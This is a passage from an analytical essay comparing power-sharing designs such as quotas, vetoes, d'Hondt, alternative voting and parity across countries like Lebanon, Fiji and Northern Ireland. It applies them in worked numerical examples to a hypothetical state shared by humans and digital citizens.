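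| Lebanon, since 1943 | 3 large, 18 in all | Fixed quotas, reserved top offices, separate family law | Quotas, revised after the war | Civil war from 1975; vacant presidency; postponed elections |
| Cyprus, 1960–63 | 2 | Fixed quotas, vetoes, separate rolls | No shared government | Collapse within about three years |
| Northern Ireland, since 1998 | 2, plus "others" | Vetoes, d'Hondt, STV | Peace | Almost ten years without a full government |
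| Malaysia, since the 1950s | 3 | Pacts between parties before elections | Multi-ethnic coalitions | Minority partners lost influence |
| Fiji, 1997–2006 | 2 | AV, guaranteed ministries, separate rolls for most seats | Neither AV nor the guarantee | Moderates lost; coups removed two governments |
| Nigeria, from 1979 | 3 large | Minimum vote in two-thirds of the states | The rule | Deadly riots after the 2011 election |
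| Bern, since 1994 | 2 | Reserved seat, geometric mean | The rule, which even losers accepted | Little, but the division was mild |

Guarantees lasted where the minority could stop the majority from repealing them. In Belgium and Northern Ireland, they survived long periods without a full government. They did not last in Cyprus, where the majority held most of the ministries and could run the state alone. Incentives were easier to remove. Malaysia's ruling coalition changed the constituencies, and Fiji's 2013 constitution abolished AV. Nigeria and Bern have kept their rules, perhaps because each rule applies to a single office and parties that dislike the result can still win power elsewhere.

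Of the cases with two main groups, only Cyprus and Fiji put voters on separate rolls, and both arrangements collapsed. But both countries, like Lebanon, also had armed men ready to intervene, and no rule about seats or ministries restrained them. In a mixed state, a company or faction that could switch off data centres or the power grid might have the same kind of power.

Eight cases are too few to settle much. They differ in wealth, neighbours and history, so almost any explanation of one outcome has a plausible rival. Foreign governments also shaped several of the results, helping in Northern Ireland and mostly doing harm in Cyprus and Lebanon. Countries tend to adopt power-sharing when conflict is already at its worst, which makes the designs look less effective than they are. Belgium and Bern adopted their rules without a war and have the calmest records, which could mean that the rules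 work or that the conflicts were easier.

### How often power-sharing takes hold

To look beyond the famous cases, Horowitz surveyed 123 countries with at least 500,000 people in regions where he thinks ethnic conflict tends to be most intense, such as Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe. According to conflict databases, 78 of them had serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010. Only about 20 of the 78 adopted any lasting form of power-sharing in central government, and nine of those arrangements survived for five years or more. He judged that four to six had achieved a reasonable degree of sustained power-sharing. The failures included Rwanda's 1993 agreement, which ended in genocide, and Sudan's 2005 agreement, which ended in the country's division.

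The count is generous in that Horowitz included any country with even one consociational or centripetal device. He left out regional self-rule without power-sharing at the centre, and deals the parties meant to be temporary. He accepts that some of his choices are debatable. Lebanon is among the 20 but not the nine, although its 1989 settlement is still in force. Kenya's 2010 rule was too new to qualify when he published. The regions he covered also exclude Belgium, Northern Ireland and Switzerland, where the results have been better.

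*What Do We Know about Power Sharing after 50 Years?* (Farag, Jung and colleagues, 2022) counted articles instead of countries and found much more favourable results. Of 373 articles published between 1969 and 2018, 229 reported positive effects, 45 negative effects and 19 mixed effects. Most of the others were not about effects. This method gives more weight to places that scholars write about often. Northern Ireland appears in 81 of the articles, and studies of it reported far more positive than negative effects, while Lebanon's results were evenly split. Farag and colleagues also warn that journals may be more likely to publish positive findings.

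The two counts measure different things, so both can be right. Horowitz's count suggests that few countries in serious trouble adopt power-sharing and keep it. The article count suggests that researchers who study power-sharing usually conclude that it did some good, at least for a time. According to Farag and colleagues, power-sharing after a war tends to secure peace in the short term but has more negative effects in the long run.

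Their results on favourable conditions are discouraging for a mixed state. Articles most often linked success to each group living in its own area, a condition that 79 articles mentioned. Only 28 mentioned the absence of a majority group and 14 mentioned economic equality, the two conditions Lijphart considers most important. Counting mentions is a crude way to measure importance, but digital citizens scattered across the same servers and cities as humans would lack the condition with the most support.

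The record of ranked voting is weaker. In *The Ethnic Implications of Preferential Voting*, Coakley and Fraenkel examined seven deeply divided places that had used it, including Fiji, Northern Ireland, Sri Lanka and Estonia, and found little evidence that it helps moderate parties. Moderates may benefit where districts have few seats, voters must rank the candidates and most people follow a party's ranking. But Coakley and Fraenkel add that such rules may simply favour large parties or produce erratic results, as Fiji's did.

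### Sharing out ten ministries

No state has tried either design with digital citizens, so the results below come from arithmetic and assumptions about how people would vote. Suppose the state of 10 million humans has ten ministries and each group votes as a bloc. The table compares Northern Ireland's d'Hondt formula with parity.

| Digital citizens | Human and digital ministers under d'Hondt | Under parity |
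|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 8 and 2 | 5 and 5 |
| 7 million | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 |
| 30 million | 2 and 8 | 5 and 5 |

With 3 million digital citizens, humans would choose the first three ministries, because their d'Hondt results of 10 million, 5 million and 3.3 million are higher than the digital citizens' 3 million. Humans could take energy, finance and justice before the digital citizens chose any ministry.

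This formula would reward copying. Digital citizens would gain a third ministry once they numbered more than 3.75 million, so a maker could add a minister by creating just over 750,000 loyal citizens. They would hold half the cabinet above 8.3 million and a majority above 12 million. Humans would lose their last ministry once digital citizens numbered more than 100 million. As with seats in parliament, parity would remove the reward for copying but leave the larger group with fewer ministers per citizen.

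Neither D'Hondt nor parity keeps hard-liners out of government. Suppose 5.5 million humans support a hard-line party that opposes digital rights and 4.5 million support a moderate one. D'Hondt gives each party four ministries in the first case, three in the second and one in the third. Parity gives the hard-liners three of the five human posts. Consociationalists would accept hard-liners in government, but Horowitz would not.

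### Who gains by saying no

A small group with two of ten ministers can be outvoted by the other eight, so it needs a veto as well as posts. A veto favours whichever side benefits from leaving things as they are. In a state shared by humans and digital minds, which side benefits depends on what the law provides while the two sides disagree.

Suppose the founding law puts no limit on copying, and the digital population doubles every six months from 3 million. Humans propose a limit and digital citizens veto it. Copying therefore continues without limit, and eighteen months later there are 24 million digital citizens, who hold seven of the ten ministries under d'Hondt instead of two. If the law had instead banned copying until both groups agreed on a rate, humans could have used the same veto to keep the ban in place forever.

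In a dispute over energy, delay could favour humans instead of digital citizens, even though both groups again have equal vetoes. Suppose the founding agreement gives humans 77 per cent of the electricity supply and digital citizens 23 per cent, in proportion to their populations. If the digital population then grows eightfold and the total supply does not grow, each digital citizen receives an eighth as much as before. Humans can veto any new division and lose nothing by waiting.

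So the negotiators would need to argue about the default at least as hard as about the veto. One solution is to penalize both sides for delay. For each month without agreement, for example, the law could cut the permitted rate of copying and move one percentage point of the energy supply to digital citizens. Each side would still work out which penalty hurt it less.

The speed of digital minds complicates this, since a year of deadlock could feel like thousands of years to a digital citizen short of electricity. Digital party leaders might gain power by waiting while their voters suffered. Digital citizens could therefore be more impatient than humans even while their numbers were growing.

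### One office and three parties

Centripetal design produces different results for the same population. Suppose the state elects a head of government by AV. The hard-line human party has 5.5 million voters and the moderate human party has 4.5 million. Every digital citizen supports a single digital party and ranks the moderates second.

| Digital voters | First party to drop out | Winner |
|---|---|---|
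| Under 1 million | None | Hard-liners, with a majority of first preferences |
| 1 to 4.5 million | Digital party | Moderates, with digital second preferences |
| 4.5 to 10 million | Moderates | Depends on the moderates' second preferences |
| Over 10 million | None | Digital party, with a majority of first preferences |

The second row is the only one in which votes pool as Horowitz intends. With 3 million digital citizens, the digital party is eliminated and its ballots transfer to the moderates, giving them 7.5 million votes against 5.5 million for the hard-liners.

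With 7 million digital citizens, the moderates come last and are eliminated before digital voters' second preferences count. The hard-liners need more than 8.5 million of the 17 million votes to win, and they have 5.5 million. They win if more than two-thirds of the moderates' voters prefer them to the digital party. Otherwise the digital party wins. The required share is 44 per cent with 5 million digital voters and 89 per cent with 9 million. The moderates cannot win in any of these cases, although they are everyone's natural compromise.

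The boundary at 4.5 million would give people who opposed digital rights a reason to create digital voters. With 4.4 million digital voters, the moderates win. A hard-line donor could then pay for 200,000 more digital citizens, all loyal to the digital party. The moderates would drop out first, and the hard-liners would win if more than 40 per cent of moderate voters preferred them to the digital party.

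Digital citizens could escape the trap by voting tactically. If 1.6 million of the 7 million put the moderates first, the moderates would have 6.1 million votes, the hard-liners 5.5 million and the digital party 5.4 million. The digital party would drop out and the moderates would win easily. Fraenkel and Grofman doubt that ordinary voters would do this, because they would have to predict both the first preferences and how everyone else ranked the parties. Copies with identical opinions might coordinate better. But they would give up their own party's chance of winning, which might be real if enough moderates preferred it to the hard-liners.

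AV results can also depend on very few ballots. In an example by Fraenkel and Grofman with 100 voters and four parties, the majority group's moderate party beats its hard-line rival by 65 to 35. When one minority voter moves the minority's hard-liners into second place, the majority's moderates drop out, and its hard-liners win by 57 to 43. The order of elimination matters this much only when the parties are close, but a maker who could predict a close count would need few copies to change the result.

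### When digital citizens disagree

A single digital party is the worst case for vote pooling. Suppose instead that 5 million digital voters support a party that mainly wants freedom to copy, and the other 4 million support one that mainly wants cheap electricity. The human parties have the same voters as before, so there are now 19 million votes and a candidate needs just over 9.5 million to win.

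| Party | First preferences | After the electricity party drops out | After the copying party drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-line human | 5.5 million | 5.5 million | 5.5 million |
| Moderate human | 4.5 million | 8.5 million | 13.5 million (wins) |
| Digital, for copying | 5 million | 5 million | out |
| Digital, for electricity | 4 million | out | out |

The moderates win this time because the electricity party's voters rank them second and the copying party's voters prefer them to the hard-liners. They could win with much less support from the electricity party's voters. If only 1.1 million of those voters ranked the moderates second and the rest ranked the other digital party second, the moderates would have 5.6 million votes and the hard-liners 5.5 million. The hard-liners would be eliminated, and the moderates would win if the hard-liners' voters preferred a moderate human to a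 digital candidate.

If every electricity voter ranked the copying party second, the 9 million votes would combine again and the moderates would be eliminated as before. So the number of digital parties matters less than whether their voters care about something a human party can offer. A human party might win the electricity voters' second preferences by promising new power stations.

Pooling could work even if the number of digital citizens grew to 30 million. If they still divided 5 to 4, one party would have about 16.7 million votes and the other 13.3 million, both less than half of the 40 million total. The human parties would be eliminated, and the 10 million human ballots would decide the result. The larger digital party would need a third of them and the smaller one two-thirds, so both would have reason to seek human support. This would protect humans until one digital party won more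 than two-thirds of the digital vote.

Under consociational design, a split among digital citizens changes which digital politicians get posts but hardly affects how many posts humans have. Under AV, how well humans do depends heavily on that split. A constitution-writer could therefore rely on elections to protect whichever group was smaller if digital citizens were expected to disagree, but would need guarantees if they were expected to vote together.

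### Getting anyone to agree

Horowitz thinks the usual problem is that few countries adopt any such design. Majorities want majority rule, while minorities want protection from it. People avoid unfamiliar rules when so much is at stake, and negotiators tend to copy successful democracies that never had such severe divisions. Leaders also believe they can tell which rules will benefit their own group, and some can return to fighting if they dislike the terms.

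A mixed state would change the first of these obstacles. Humans who expected to be outnumbered could want guarantees while they were still strong.

Whether both sides would sign depends on how certain that future is. Suppose they must choose permanently between d'Hondt and parity, and expect the digital population either to stay at 3 million or to reach 30 million. D'Hondt would give each group eight ministries in one case and two in the other, while parity would give each group five in both. Suppose also that each side fears losing power more than it enjoys dominating, so it values eight ministries at 100 points, five at 70 and two at zero.

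Humans would then prefer parity if they thought the chance of growth to 30 million was above 30 per cent, and digital citizens would prefer it if they thought the chance was below 70 per cent. Both would sign if their estimates fell between those figures. If growth were nearly certain, digital citizens would do better to wait, and if it were very unlikely, humans would have no reason to share. Foresight therefore makes agreement more likely only while the forecast is uncertain, which is close to the condition Horowitz saw in Nigeria in 1978. The exact limits depend on the invented points, but the pattern holds whenever both sides fear loss more than they value gain.

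Unlike ordinary majorities, humans could also avoid ever becoming a minority by limiting the creation of digital minds or refusing them the vote. Lebanon suggests that a group afraid of being outnumbered may choose fixed shares and no census over a generous settlement. Early agreement in a mixed state may therefore be more likely than Horowitz's count suggests, but the terms would probably favour humans.

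Centripetal rules have a different difficulty, which is getting them adopted in time. According to Horowitz, parties usually adopt them when the majority is divided and one of its parties needs the minority's votes. In the example, the human moderates would want AV while there were between 1 million and 4.5 million digital voters, but the hard-liners would oppose it because they would win under first past the post. Once there were more than 5.5 million digital voters, first past the post would elect the digital party, and the hard-liners might want AV so that they could receive the moderates' second preferences. AV might then pass, but it would no longer help the people it was meant for.

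### Binding minds that do not exist yet

If 3 million digital citizens agreed to a settlement and the digital population then grew to 30 million, at least nine in ten digital citizens would have had no part in making it. Human constitutions also bind people born after they were written, but children usually share many of their parents' interests and arrive slowly enough to join debates over amendments. A digital generation might last only months. Horowitz notes that even among humans, the majority's next leaders may be impatient with an agreement they didn't make.

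Some new minds have a better representative than others. An exact copy begins with the opinions of its original, so the original's consent is reasonable evidence of what the copy would have accepted. A newly designed mind has no original to represent it, and its maker would be a poor substitute because the maker may want cheap labour or votes.

Shulman and Bostrom extend their principle of equal moral status to how a mind came into existence. This rules out the harshest terms, such as a constitution that gives later digital citizens fewer rights merely because a company made them after the founding. Parity is harder to judge because it gives everyone the same status but unequal influence. Federations often accept a similar arrangement for small regions, as Malaysia does for Sabah and Sarawak.

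A maker could avoid later complaints by designing new minds to like the settlement. Shulman and Bostrom see two reasons this might be less objectionable than altering a child's genes. Programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. And a digital mind might hold the preference without the guilt or inner conflict a human might suffer.

These reasons bear on whether the design harms the new mind, but they don't show that the settlement is fair. A mind built to approve of parity would approve of it whether there were 30 million digital citizens or 300 million, so its approval is no evidence that parity is fair in either case. A better test would be to ask digital minds without that built-in preference, or ask whether humans would accept the same terms for their own descendants if humans could reproduce as fast as digital minds.

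Bargaining strength is also a poor guide. Shulman and Bostrom warn that weighing interests by bargaining power comes "perilously close" to letting might make right. Humans would be strongest at the founding, before most digital citizens existed, and any terms that depended on that strength would look worse over time. The easiest terms to defend are those either group would want if it were the smaller one, such as protection from deletion or starvation, an equal right to vote, and a fair court. Exact shares of ministries and energy are harder to justify to people who never agreed to them.

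### Combining the designs

*Konsociační demokracie a její alternativy v plurálních společnostech* (Charvát, 2018) describes a third model, "integrative consensualism", which is meant to keep the strengths of both designs. Ben Reilly and Andrew Reynolds conclude in *Electoral System and Conflict in Divided Societies* that no single electoral system suits every divided society. The best choice depends on how intense the conflict is and where the groups live.

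Some mixtures of the two designs would weaken a party's incentive to seek votes from the other group. If the state allocated every ministry by d'Hondt, a moderate who won the AV contest with 3 million digital second preferences would lead a cabinet of four hard-liners, four moderates and two digital ministers, the same cabinet a winning hard-liner would lead. Digital citizens would have a friendlier head of government, but the moderate party would have gained no extra ministries by courting them.

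A more promising mixture would use different tools for different powers. The head of government could be the candidate with the highest geometric mean of human and digital vote shares, so that population growth alone would not change the winner. The winner could choose any cabinet that included both groups. Each group would have a veto only over a short list of subjects, such as the right to exist, minimum supplies of energy and food, the limits on copying and the electoral rules themselves. Ordinary taxes and spending would pass by majority. This arrangement would prevent the kind of veto that Turkish Cypriots used against taxes, and would stop a majority from rewriting the electoral rules as Malaysia's majority did. Judges would still have to decide which bills touched the protected subjects.

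Burundi's requirement that every party include both groups on its list would be easier to evade in a mixed state. A Hutu party has to recruit existing Tutsi, who have their own opinions. A hard-line human party could instead commission digital minds that shared its views exactly and run them as candidates. The law could require candidates to have been citizens for several years, but a party could commission them that far before an election.

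Bogaards calls vote pooling inside a consociation a possible "wedge", a small addition that gradually changes how the whole system works. He also warns that it can do harm, because AV helped to wreck power-sharing in Fiji. In Bosnia, attempts to add such rules later have met strong resistance, so a mixed state that wanted both designs would do better to adopt them together at the start.

### Guarantees with an expiry date

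Another way to avoid being stuck is to make the guarantees temporary. South Africa's interim constitution of 1994 gave minorities a few guarantees that would in effect expire. Horowitz considers this an exception, because a minority strong enough to demand guarantees will normally refuse to let them lapse.

In a mixed state, opposition might come from the majority instead. Suppose the guarantees would end after five years, and everyone expected 30 million digital citizens by then. Digital citizens, still the minority, might accept the date, but humans would refuse it. If nobody could predict the growth, both sides might want the guarantees to continue.

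The wording of the expiry clause would bring back the problem of delay. If the guarantees ended unless both groups renewed them, whichever group had become the majority could abolish them by doing nothing. The minority could keep them forever if ending them required both groups to agree. A compromise would be to keep the guarantees but require a new negotiation every few years, and to weaken them slightly each time the talks failed. That would put pressure on the minority without removing its protection all at once.

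The guarantees could also end once a party had won at least a quarter of the vote in each group at two elections in a row, which would suggest that politics no longer followed the line between humans and digital minds. A maker of digital minds could fake this result. If a human party had no support among 7 million digital voters, adding about 2.3 million new digital citizens trained to vote for it would bring its support to a quarter of the digital roll.

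A test based on human votes alone would be harder to manipulate by copying, if the state could keep copies of uploaded humans off the human roll. The guarantees would end once a quarter of humans had twice voted for a party whose supporters were mostly digital. Digital citizens would have to win those votes by persuasion, and hard-line humans could not easily stop their neighbours from voting that way. But if humans were the protected minority, they would know that each vote for such a party brought the end of their own protection closer.
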